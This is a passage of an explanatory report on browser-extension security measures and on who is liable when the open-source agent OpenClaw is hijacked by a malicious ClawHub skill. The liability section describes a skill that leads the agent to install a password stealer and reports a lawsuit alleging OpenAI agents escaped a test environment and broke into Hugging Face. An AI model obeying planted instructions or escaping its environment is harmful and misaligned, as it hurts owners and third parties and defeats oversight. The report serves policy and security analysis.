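In the early 2010s, many unwanted extensions came from other software on the user's computer. A program could offer to add a companion extension to Chrome, but Chrome was supposed to prompt the user first. Chromium Blog's *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* (2013) reported that some programs bypassed this prompt and silently installed extensions that changed browser settings. This was a leading cause of complaints from Windows users.

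From 27 May 2014, Chrome on Windows accepted only extensions hosted on the Chrome Web Store, Google's official registry. *Protecting Chrome users from malicious extensions* (Kay, 2014) listed exceptions for developers testing their own work and companies managing employees' computers. The rule also didn't cover Chrome's developer channel, an early-release edition.

According to Leichtling (2015), in *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions*, attackers soon exploited that last exception with malware that moved people into the developer channel without their consent and then installed extensions from outside the store. Google extended the rule to every Windows edition in May 2015 and to Macs in July.

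Websites could still offer inline installation, which let users install an extension from the store by clicking a button on another site. Chromium Blog's *Protecting users from deceptive inline installation* (2015) describes an advert that looked like a software update but installed an extension. Google first disabled inline installation only for extensions linked to deceptive sites and adverts. By January 2018, fewer than 3 percent of extensions still used such tricks, but those extensions drew 90 percent more complaints on average than the rest, according to Chromium Blog's *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018).

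Google then ended inline installation for everyone. Chromium Blog (2018) announced that new extensions would lose the feature on 12 June and existing ones on 12 September. Users would have to visit the store page, where they could read about an extension before installing it.

Google published a figure after each change. The last comes from Chromium Blog's *Taking Action on Deceptive Installation Tactics* (2019).

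| Change | What Google counted | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|
| Store-only installation on Windows, from May 2014 | Requests for help with removing unwanted extensions | 75 percent by May 2015 |
| Inline installation disabled for deceptive sites, from August 2015 | User complaints | 65 percent by January 2018 |
| Inline installation ended for all extensions, from June 2018 | Complaints about unwanted extensions | 18 percent by May 2019 |

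The first result is the most convincing because the fall was large and came within a year of a rule that blocked a specific method. But Google didn't publish the underlying numbers or compare them with a group that the rule didn't affect, such as Chrome users on the Mac, who had no such rule until July 2015.

A bigger weakness is that people complain about what they notice, and they are much more likely to notice a new home page or extra adverts than an extension copying their browsing history. The figures are good evidence that the rules reduced unwanted installations, but they provide little evidence about theft by extensions that people chose to install.

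### Compulsory signing in Firefox

Mozilla took a less restrictive approach. Developers had always been free to offer Firefox extensions on their own websites, and under the policy announced in Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015), they could continue if Mozilla signed each extension first. A signature lets Firefox confirm that Mozilla has processed that exact file. Mozilla's reasons, quoted in Linux Pro Magazine's *Mozilla Signs Firefox Add-Ons*, included extensions that changed people's home page and search settings without consent or inserted adverts into web pages.

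Developers get a signature by uploading the extension to Mozilla's site, even if they plan to distribute it elsewhere. gHacks' *Mozilla to require add-ons to be signed in the future* reported that Mozilla planned to start with warnings in mid-2015. The timetable slipped, and Firefox began refusing unsigned extensions by default that December.

Many developers objected to the extra work and to Mozilla's central control over extensions it didn't host. Mozilla acknowledged both concerns in *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) but kept the signing rule. According to *Signing and distributing your add-on*, Mozilla lets people run unsigned extensions by changing a setting in certain editions of Firefox, including those for developers and for organisations that want fewer updates.

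It is hard to say how much signing helped. Mozilla's 2015 posts came before enforcement, so they contain no results, and there is no published fall in complaints like Google's. Signing should have made silent installation harder, since a program could no longer add an extension that Mozilla had never seen. But Mozilla can still sign a harmful extension if its checks miss the problem.

### Banning code that arrives after review

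Like some malicious skills on ClawHub, an extension could pass review and then load harmful code from its developer's server. Google responded in late 2020 by releasing Manifest V3, a new version of the rules for Chrome extensions.

According to Google's *Manifest V3*, an extension can now run only the JavaScript in its own package, where reviewers can inspect it. Extensions also can't turn ordinary text into code while they are running, according to *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025). Under the rules in Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations*, they can still download data, but not anything the browser executes. For example, an extension can fetch a list of prices but not a new program for processing them.

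The move from Manifest V2 to V3 took years. Google first planned to drop V2 by January 2023 but postponed this after developers objected. *It's not Easy* (Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues, 2025) notes that only 76.8 percent of the extensions in the store had moved to V3 by September 2025.

In *Manifest V3 Unveiled*, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) tested whether existing malicious extensions would still work under Manifest V3. They automatically converted 517 malicious Manifest V2 extensions to V3, ran each one in a browser, and watched for attempts to contact addresses known to be malicious. Only 154 (30 percent) still worked. The number rose to 290 (56 percent) after they added a permitted declaration that let the extensions load outside code.

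Not all 227 failures can be credited to V3, because the converter couldn't handle every extension and could break legitimate ones too. Attackers could also rewrite extensions by hand, so the share that could work under V3 is probably higher than 56 percent. V3 makes attackers do more work and gives reviewers more to examine, but these results don't show that it reduced the number of victims.

An extension can steal some kinds of data without outside code, for example by copying what someone types and sending it away. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, a study of harmful extensions that pose as AI tools, found that attackers had adapted to V3 and were still stealing data and redirecting people to other sites.

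### How much malware got through?

Two large studies measured malicious extensions in Google's store, and their results look very different. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) described Google's own detection system, WebEval, which combined automated analysis with human review. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024), by researchers at Stanford University and the German research centre CISPA, used ChromeStats, an independent archive that visits the store once a day and keeps copies of extensions that later disappear.

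| | Jagpal and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Three years, published in 2015 | July 2020 to May 2023 |
| Malicious extensions | 9,523, nearly 10 percent of all those submitted | 10,426 that Google removed for malware |
| Time before removal | 25 minutes or less from creation for half of them | 380 days on average from the last update |
| Reach | Over 50 million users, from fewer than 100 extensions | 280 million installations |

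The removal times probably differ mostly because the two teams observed different sets of extensions. Jagpal and colleagues counted everything that developers submitted, including extensions that Google caught almost immediately. Hsu and colleagues relied on an archive that collected data once a day, which would miss many of those, so they mainly studied extensions that Google had not caught quickly. Averages are also sensitive to extreme cases, such as TeleApp, an extension that remained available for eight and a half years after its last update.

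The 380 days reported by Hsu and colleagues could understate or overstate how long an extension was dangerous. They call the figure a minimum because an extension could have been harmful before its last update. But under Manifest V2, an extension could also start loading harmful code long after its last update, which would make the dangerous period shorter than the measured one. The two studies therefore don't show that Google became slower at removing malware.

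The studies agree that a few extensions can do a lot of damage. Google stopped about 99 percent of the malware in Jagpal's study before it spread widely, yet the remaining 1 percent or so reached more than 50 million people. A few popular extensions matter more than thousands that nobody installed, so WebEval's detection rate of 96.5 percent is less reassuring than it sounds.

Hsu and colleagues also counted 63.3 million installations of extensions that broke the store's policies and 2.9 million installations of extensions with known flaws. With the malware included, the total is about 346 million installations. The number of people is lower because someone who installed three such extensions is counted three times.

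Users gave little warning of the danger. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the rest had a median score of almost five out of five. Hsu and colleagues thought fake reviews were unlikely to be the main explanation, since so many of the extensions had no reviews. Users probably didn't know anything was wrong.

Google also seems to have missed some obvious clues. In early 2023 it removed three of nine screenshot extensions for breaking its policies, nearly two months apart, although all nine contained the same background code. One developer still had 434 extensions in the store after 1,041 others were removed for malware. Comparing new submissions with known malware and reviewing repeat offenders more closely would take fairly little effort. Identical code doesn't prove bad intent, though. In one group of extensions with the same code, some lacked the permissions that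 made the others dangerous.

The permission system gave reviewers limited help in identifying malicious extensions. Malicious extensions requested a median of four browser features, compared with one for harmless extensions, but the two groups requested mostly the same kinds. Malicious extensions were less likely to request access to every website. Many instead listed large numbers of Google addresses individually, perhaps because a request for all websites leads to a closer review.

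Automatic detection is harder in practice than in the laboratory. Rosenzweig and colleagues trained a system on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed and 63,598 that seemed harmless, and it reached 98 percent accuracy in tests. When they ran it on 35,462 more recent extensions, it flagged over 1,000. They checked about a fifth of these by hand and could confirm only 68 as malicious. Those 68 had more than 13 million users in total.

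According to Rosenzweig and colleagues, detectors trained on old extensions get worse because extensions change over time, a problem known as "concept drift". They also found that VirusTotal, which ClawHub uses to check skills, performed poorly on malicious extensions that Google had already taken down.

Two cases are good evidence that outside researchers are useful and that Google's review had missed many malicious extensions. In *Malicious Browser Extensions at Scale*, DeKoven, Savage and colleagues identified more than 1,700 malicious extensions in six weeks of work at Facebook. Google also removed over 500 from its store after a single researcher's report, according to Naked Security's *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip-off*.

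### When a trusted extension turns bad

Chrome normally updates extensions without asking the user. This delivers fixes quickly, but it also lets anyone who gains control of a popular extension send new code to all its users. Store-only installation doesn't stop this, because the update comes from the store. Manifest V3 doesn't either, if the harmful code is inside the package.

Someone can gain control of an extension by buying it. The developer of The Great Suspender, which saved memory by pausing unused tabs, sold it to an unknown buyer in 2020. Google removed it as malware in 2021. Pantelaios and Kapravelos list it among the extensions that security reports have linked to the theft of user data. The buyer had legitimate control of the extension, as did the stranger who took over event-stream on npm.

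Attackers can also take over a developer's account. In December 2024, an employee of the data-security company Cyberhaven received an email that appeared to come from the Chrome Web Store. The email linked to a genuine Google page, where the employee unknowingly gave an outside app permission to manage the company's extension. The attackers didn't need the employee's password, and two-factor login didn't stop them. Their malicious version of the extension passed the store's review and was available for about 25 hours.

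Attackers had other targets besides Cyberhaven. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) cites a BleepingComputer report on how they hijacked 35 Chrome extensions.

A year later, attackers used a leaked key to publish a malicious version of the Trust Wallet extension, which holds cryptocurrency. The company put the losses at about $8.5 million. It suspected the key had leaked during the second Shai-Hulud outbreak on npm, which would mean that a weakness in one registry helped attackers get into another.

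In December 2025, Koi, the company that exposed ClawHavoc, described a group whose Chrome and Microsoft Edge extensions had reached 4.3 million users. Some of the extensions had been legitimate for years before an update made them malicious. Around the start of 2026, OX Security reported two fake AI assistants with about 900,000 users that copied people's conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

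Permissions offer some protection against bad updates. If a new version asks for significantly more access, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. But an attacker can avoid this check by targeting an extension that already has access to every website. A release delay like pnpm's would help more in a case like Cyberhaven's, where two days would have been enough.

### Do people understand permission prompts?

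The best-known evidence on permission prompts comes from Android phones. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Chrome's warnings give users much the same choice when they install an extension.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory group, 42 percent didn't know that permissions existed. The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed an app to do, and only 3 percent answered all three correctly.

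The warnings had some effect. A fifth of the laboratory participants could give concrete details of a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. The high ratings of malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store suggest that reviews haven't protected users there, although extensions and phone apps may attract different reviewers.

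One alternative is to ask for permission when an app tries to use a resource, so that the person can see what it is for. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, a 2017 Android study of this approach, 95 percent of participants blocked at least one request, and on average they refused 60 percent of requests. People evidently have preferences about access, even if they ignore a list at installation.

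Asking only the first time still leads to mistakes because circumstances change. Someone might let an app use their location while they are looking at a map but not when the phone is in their pocket. The same study found that reusing the first answer went against the user's wishes about 15 percent of the time. Apps make so many requests that this error rate could mean thousands of unwanted accesses per person each day.

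Prompting users every time an app requests sensitive data isn't practical either. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) found that these requests were too frequent, even if the phone showed prompts only for the most important kinds of data. Constant prompts will teach people to click without reading, but a system that rarely prompts them will get some decisions wrong.

Google has tried to make Chrome interrupt users less often. In *Shhh...be Quiet!*, Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021) found that 74 percent of Chrome's permission prompts were requests from websites to send notifications. Users accepted 10 percent of these on desktop and 21 percent on Android. Google tested a less intrusive prompt for sites that most people refused and for users who kept refusing. In *Don't Interrupt Me*, Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) reported that this prompt cut the average refusal rate by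 30 percent and the average acceptance rate by only 5 percent.

The experiment is good evidence that annoyance fell, since most of the prompts that disappeared were ones people didn't want. It is weaker evidence about security, because an unwanted notification does much less harm than an extension reading someone's email, and the experiment didn't measure whether people made better decisions about dangerous requests.

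### The dispute over ad blockers

Rules against harmful extensions can also restrict useful ones. Under Chrome's Manifest V2, an ad blocker could examine each request a page made and decide whether to stop it. Malware could use the same ability to monitor or redirect browsing. Manifest V3 removes this ability from most extensions. Instead, an ad blocker gives Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them.

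Critics say the replacement is less capable. Pantelaios and Kapravelos note that it limits the filters an extension can use and that privacy tools may need frequent updates to keep their lists current. Many people also doubted that security was Google's only motive, because the company earns most of its money from advertising.

The move to Manifest V3 also burdened small developers and their users. *Chrome Warning About Manifest V2 Extensions* (2025) quotes Jon Parise, who decided that moving an extension to V3 wasn't worth the work because the result wouldn't be better. Users of another extension, StopTheMadness Pro, had to keep Chrome's developer mode on permanently to run it. A security rule that leads ordinary people to turn on developer features may create a new risk.

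Google replied that the new design improves privacy and performance as well as security, and Google changed several parts after developers complained. In November 2023, the Chrome team wrote that Google had addressed the "known critical platform gaps" and would resume the move to Manifest V3 (Dunk, 2023, *PSA*).

V3's ban on outside code has a clear security purpose, because reviewers can't check code they never receive. The case for its restrictions on ad blockers is weaker. Chrome removed the power to block requests but still lets extensions with the right permissions observe them, so the change limits spying extensions less than ad blockers. Mozilla also bans outside code in Firefox extensions, but its version of V3 keeps the older blocking method, so a browser can ban outside code without restricting ad blockers.

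## Who is liable when a free agent causes a loss?

The rules that npm, PyPI and the browser makers adopted can prevent some losses. When a free agent still causes one, its owner will usually bear it unless a bank refunds the money. The thief is liable but hard to find, and the people who wrote the agent have strong legal protection. The owner has a better chance of recovering money from a company that sells the agent as a service, but even the new EU rules on defective products may not cover stolen money.

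### One theft and six possible payers

Suppose someone installs OpenClaw on a laptop and adds a ClawHub skill for tracking investments. The skill gets the agent to install a program that copies saved passwords, as the ClawHavoc skills did. A thief uses the passwords to take $8,000 from the owner's accounts, and the program also destroys a folder of family photos.

| Who | Why they might have to pay | What gets in the way |
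|---|---|---|
| The owner | They bear whatever nobody else repays | A bank may have to refund them |
| The skill's author | Theft and fraud | Usually anonymous, and often abroad |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | Unsafe defaults or a flaw in the code | The licence, and an EU exemption for non-commercial free software |
| ClawHub | It offered the skill and may have rated it safe | US protection for sites that host other people's material |
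| A company selling a hosted version | It sold an unsafe product | Contract terms in the US, and limits on the losses EU rules cover |
| The model provider | Its model followed the harmful instructions | Contract terms, and the difficulty of proving a defect |

An owner who loses money is often most likely to recover it from their bank. Under US federal rules, a consumer who reports the theft of their login within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50 to unauthorised electronic payments. The limit then rises to $500, and someone who ignores their bank statements for more than 60 days can lose more. EU rules also require refunds, with exceptions for gross negligence. These protections don't normally cover cryptocurrency, which many ClawHavoc skills targeted. A bank might also refuse a refund if the agent made the payment, arguing that the owner had given the agent access to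 the account.

### What a licence disclaimer does

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the software. The licence provides the program "as is", without any warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for damages, including claims based on negligence. These terms are a serious obstacle to suing the maintainers for someone who installed the program for free.

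The disclaimer is weaker against people who never accepted the licence. If the thief also copied private messages a friend had sent the owner, the friend has no agreement with OpenClaw that could limit a claim. A disclaimer also doesn't normally excuse deliberate harm. California, for example, doesn't enforce contract terms that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury, so the skill's author couldn't use a licence to avoid liability.

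Misleading statements outside the licence can also support a separate claim. The owner's lawyer might quote the assurance on OpenClaw's security page that it "ships with conservative defaults". The maintainers could answer that they openly document the setting that lets shell commands run without approval.

In the EU, a company can't use a disclaimer to escape liability for a defective product. This rule matters little to OpenClaw's volunteers, because the same law exempts most free software that nobody supplies commercially.

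### Could the owner sue in the United States?

To win a negligence claim against the maintainers, the owner would have to prove that they owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the loss. The owner would most likely cite the shell default as the failure. The maintainers could reply that a criminal caused the theft and that the owner chose to install the skill. Many American courts also apply the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a special relationship, which downloading a free program probably doesn't create.

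The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 also protects unpaid maintainers who volunteer for a non-profit against claims of ordinary negligence, though not gross negligence. It doesn't protect the non-profit itself or its paid staff, and it would have been little help to OpenClaw's maintainers before the foundation existed.

Since January 2026, California Civil Code's *CIV § 1714.46* has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. According to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the law's author was thinking of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the wording also fits agents and their owners. If the hijacked agent sent fraudulent emails to the owner's friends and they sued, the owner couldn't use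 the agent's autonomy as a defense. Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much of the blame belongs to someone else.

A case against OpenAI may test this rule. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a complaint dated 29 September from the legal non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology against OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint relies on California's computer crime law and the ban on the autonomy defence. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

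A ruling against OpenAI wouldn't settle the owner's case. OpenAI both built and ran its agents, and Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports an allegation that it knew they were out of control. With OpenClaw, the maintainers write the software, another company supplies the model and the owner runs the agent, so each can blame the others. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic also considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

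The attack could still affect negligence claims against businesses. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that companies using agents will increasingly have to take reasonable precautions, because attacks by agents now look foreseeable. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, proposed treating AI systems as products and letting people sue over defects.

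ClawHub has a different defence, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), customers sued after losing cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app from Apple's App Store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked the claims that depended on Apple's failure to keep the app out. It didn't block claims about Apple's own statements on the store's safety, but those claims failed because the customers hadn't described the deception in enough detail.

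That case is close to the worked example, and it suggests that ClawHub wouldn't be liable merely for hosting the skill. ClawHub's defence would be weaker if it had rated the skill "Pass", because the owner could argue that the claim concerned ClawHub's own statement and not the skill author's. The owner would still need to prove that they relied on the rating and that it was misleading, and a cautiously worded rating may not be.

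Hosting companies and model providers have paying customers, but they normally limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms, for instance, capped most claims at the greater of $100 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. Many such contracts also require private arbitration.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a customer to sue. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. An unsafe default might qualify, since many users don't know it exists. But the FTC Act mostly covers businesses run for profit, so the agency could much more easily pursue a company selling OpenClaw than the non-profit foundation. Since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the agency has also found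 it harder to recover money for victims.

### What the EU's product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It covers software, including software that runs on a company's servers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. The 1985 directive it replaces still applies to older products.

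Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A supplier can be acting commercially even if the program is free, for example if it requires users' personal data and uses it for advertising. If a company builds exempt software into a product that it sells, the company can be liable for defects in that software, while the original developers remain exempt.

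A company that sold a hosted version of OpenClaw would therefore be in a much weaker position than the maintainers. Warnings alone wouldn't make an unsafe product safe, because courts must consider the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The thief's part in the loss wouldn't reduce the company's liability, but the owner's own negligence, such as failing to install an update, could.

The company's responsibility for a skill that the owner added is less clear. In the directive's example, a smart television is advertised as including a video app that the buyer has to download, and the television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the app. But a manufacturer doesn't become responsible for an add-on merely by making it possible to install one. A company that promoted ClawHub's skills as part of its service would be more likely to be liable than one whose customers found them on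 their own.

A skill that contains no code may fall outside the directive, which treats software, but not information, as a product. A harmful script would count as software, but a page of English instructions might count as information, even though an agent can turn both into the same command.

The biggest obstacle to the owner's claim is the kind of loss. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of private data, so the owner could claim the cost of restoring the photos, unless they could restore them free from a backup. Financial loss alone doesn't trigger liability, so the $8,000 would probably fall outside the directive. The directive also excludes files used for work, even if the owner used them privately too, which rules out many losses on a freelancer's laptop.

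The model provider sells a commercial service, so it can't rely on the exemption for free software, and the owner could in principle claim against it. The owner would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the damage, though a court can order the provider to disclose evidence and can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Models are well known to tend to follow hostile instructions, so the provider could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered this weakness. It could argue that every current model has some similar weakness and that the agent's designer should have limited what the model could do.

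The owner would have to rely on national contract or negligence law to recover the stolen money. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such negligence claims easier, but decided in 2025 to withdraw it.

### Does EU law require secure defaults?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices, and regulators can enforce it before anyone suffers a loss. The Act's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable flaws. Where appropriate, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. The most serious violations can cost a company €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

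A commercial product with OpenClaw's current defaults for shell commands would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But manufacturers apply them based on their own risk assessments, and the annex doesn't define a secure default for an agent. A company could argue that its customers want broad access. Detailed technical standards would help settle the question, but as of September the EU hadn't yet published any official ones, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026).

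The act is taking effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours, send more details within 72 hours, and submit a final report later. These reporting rules also cover products already on sale. Most other duties, including secure defaults, start on 11 December 2027. The EU's legal database marks the act as amended, but *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a September guide from the law firm Orrick, still gives these dates.

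A breach could also help the owner in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, judges must presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the owner suffered. The company can try to prove otherwise.

The two laws don't cover the same products. A service that people use only through a web browser can fall under the Product Liability Directive but outside the Cyber Resilience Act. If the company also supplies a desktop or phone app that depends on its servers, the act covers both the app and the servers' part in running it. Fong reported in *AI agent OpenClaw sparks security alarm in China* that major cloud platforms offered OpenClaw with one-click installation. In the EU, such a platform's legal position might depend on whether it sold the agent as its own product or only rented out a computer with the program on it.

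### How would the OpenClaw Foundation be classed?

The Cyber Resilience Act treats free software as commercial if its supplier makes money from it. Selling technical support for more than it costs can be enough, and so can using the program as a platform to sell other services. Donations from companies don't by themselves make a project commercial, and neither do regular releases. A non-profit can be exempt from the manufacturer's duties if it spends any surplus on its non-profit aims.

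The act created the role of open-source steward for organisations like this. A steward provides lasting support for free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project going, but it isn't treated as a manufacturer. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit because it employs staff to develop the program, and Nvidia, which builds NemoClaw on top of OpenClaw, contributes engineers. Regular contributions from companies that use the software in their own products are one sign that it is meant for commercial use.

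OpenAI's role is harder to classify because it is a major donor, employs Steinberger and sells models that OpenClaw's users can connect to. If OpenAI published OpenClaw itself, regulators could well decide that it was using a free program to sell a paid service, which would make it a manufacturer. But a separate non-profit foundation publishes OpenClaw, and the income from the models goes to OpenAI, not the foundation. The foundation is therefore probably a steward, though this could change if it began charging for ClawHub or selling a hosted version.

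Under the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), a steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and, to the extent that it helps develop the software, report exploited flaws. It doesn't have to supply secure defaults, and regulators can't fine it for breaking the Cyber Resilience Act. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 24 CRA* gives 11 December 2027 as the start date for these duties. OpenClaw already has a security policy and a process for handling reports, so the steward role might change little for it.

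Registries are also largely exempt, because hosting free software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it commercially. So the EU's most direct rule on defaults would apply to companies that sell versions of OpenClaw, but not to the foundation that chooses the defaults most people get.

The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on 27 July 2026. According to Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source*, it confirms that freely available open-source software is generally exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. The risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive ruling. Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reported a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation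 that 66 percent of people working on open-source software were unaware of the Act's deadline and unprepared for it.

### What did liability change at Equifax and Avast?

In 2017, attackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free component for building web applications. The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that relies mainly on volunteers, had released a fix in March. Equifax failed to install it everywhere, and in May attackers began stealing the records of about 147 million people.

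In a 2019 settlement with the FTC, another federal agency and the states, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, improve its security and submit to outside assessments. The Apache Software Foundation paid nothing. This seems fair, because Apache had already released a fix for the flaw in its software, while Equifax held the data and made money from it.

It is harder to show that the settlement made other companies install fixes faster. In January 2022, the FTC cited Equifax in warning companies to deal with Log4Shell, a flaw in another free Apache component. Almost three years later, the software company Sonatype reported that 13 percent of downloads of that component were still of vulnerable versions. The share might have been higher without the threat of liability, but there is no comparison group.

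The case also depended on there being a company between the free software and the people harmed. When someone installs OpenClaw on their own laptop, there is no such company, and the person who failed to install the fix is also the victim.

Avast, which gave away much of its own software, collected people's browsing histories through its antivirus programs and browser extensions, and its subsidiary Jumpshot sold them to more than 100 buyers. According to the FTC, Avast had promised that its products would protect people from tracking. In 2024, Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data from its products for advertising.

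Avast had already closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after journalists exposed the sales, so the FTC's order didn't end the practice. The order did make resuming the sales much riskier, and it provided money for customers. It also shows that the FTC can act against a company that gives its product away but makes money in another way. That could matter for a business that offers a free agent and sells what the agent learns about its owner.

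### Laws on default passwords

California and the UK have directly regulated one default setting, the factory password. Many cameras and routers used to come with the same password on every unit. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over hundreds of thousands of devices by trying about 60 common factory logins, and attackers used those devices to knock websites offline.

Since January 2020, California has required most internet-connected devices with a login to have either a unique password or a setup process that makes the user create one. The UK has had a similar rule since 29 April 2024, and also requires manufacturers to publish how to report flaws and to state how long they will provide security updates. UK regulators can fine a company up to £10 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Only government lawyers can enforce the California law, so individual buyers can't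 sue under it.

These rules are easy to check, because an inspector can buy two cameras and compare their passwords. But there is little good evidence on whether the rules reduced the number of hijacked devices. Old cameras stay in use for years, and manufacturers that changed their products for California may have sold the same versions elsewhere, which makes it hard to compare places. Attackers also use flaws that have nothing to do with passwords.

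Neither law covers a program like OpenClaw, since both apply to physical devices. OpenClaw's setup also already generates a separate token for each gateway. A similar rule for agents would have to address what the agent can do after the owner logs in, which is harder to define than a unique password.

### What officials asked of OpenClaw's users

While these laws were taking effect, several governments warned people about OpenClaw. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Critical vulnerability in OpenClaw allows 1‑click remote code execution* (2026) covered the flaw that exposed an owner's access token through a malicious link. The Centre later warned about other flaws, each time urging people to install the fix quickly.

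*Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026) records one Dutch member of parliament's questions and the government's answers. State Secretary Aerdts repeated the advice in the Dutch data protection authority's warning, urged people to be very cautious with OpenClaw, and named unclear responsibility for an assistant's actions as one of the risks.

CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the advice from CNCERT, China's national team for responding to cyberattacks.

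| Body | Date in 2026 | What it asked users to do |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 2 February | Install the fix with the highest priority after testing it, and watch for suspicious activity |
| Dutch data protection authority | 12 February | Keep agents like OpenClaw off systems with sensitive or confidential data |
| CNCERT | 10 March | Keep the gateway off the public internet, require a login, run the agent in a container, avoid plain-text keys, keep logs and install skills only from trusted sources |

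The Dutch advice is the simplest to follow, but it rules out much of what people want an assistant for, such as reading their email. CNCERT's list is more useful to a company with technical staff than to someone who has never opened a command line. CNCERT also told users to turn off automatic updates for add-ons but install security fixes promptly, so they have to keep checking for fixes themselves.

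The Hacker News (2026) quoted CNCERT as saying that OpenClaw has "inherently weak default security configurations". The precautions the article listed were for users, so each user would have to fix a weakness that the maintainers could have fixed once for everyone. There are no published figures on how many people followed any of the advice.

A court might award less compensation to an owner who ignored the warnings. The warnings would also make it hard for a company that sold OpenClaw with the same weaknesses to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

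### Should volunteers have to pay?

The best argument for making maintainers liable is that they choose the defaults. One change to OpenClaw's code could protect every new user, whereas a warning protects only those who find and change a setting. Liability would also make maintainers pay for some of the losses caused by releasing software quickly, which can include a user's savings even when the program is free.

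But most volunteers earn no income from their software that they could use to pay damages or buy insurance. Someone who fixed a spelling mistake in a project with more than 900 contributors might worry about a claim from a stranger in another country. Some people would stop publishing their code, and others might publish it anonymously, which would make flaws harder to report. Liability could also discourage maintainers from publishing security advisories, since each one could become evidence against them. Fermigier recalls that the EU's 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act alarmed free-software developers, mainly because it was unclear what would count as commercial activity.

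The US government took a view similar to the one the EU eventually adopted. Its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making software companies liable for insecure products and limiting their power to disclaim that liability. The government argued that liability shouldn't fall on the open-source developer of a component that a company puts in a commercial product. Congress didn't enact the proposal that year.

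That principle works well for a component like Apache Struts but less well for OpenClaw, which people install directly. If the law exempts the maintainers and there is no seller, the owner bears the loss. OpenClaw is also no longer simply a volunteer project, since it has paid staff and backing from some of the world's richest technology companies.

The law could reasonably treat an individual contributor differently from a well-funded foundation. A contributor should be liable for deliberate harm, such as planting malware, but not for an honest mistake. A foundation could have a duty to supply secure defaults and fix serious flaws, and regulators could have the power to order changes. This would deal with the cause of many losses without exposing the project to thousands of claims. However, the project would lose some independence, and a small foundation without OpenClaw's backers might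 close instead of complying.

The Product Liability Directive lets EU countries set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover damages because nobody is liable, preferably without using public money. Companies that profit from free agents could help fund these schemes. But a scheme limited to the damage that the directive covers might pay to restore the family photos but not reimburse the owner's $8,000.

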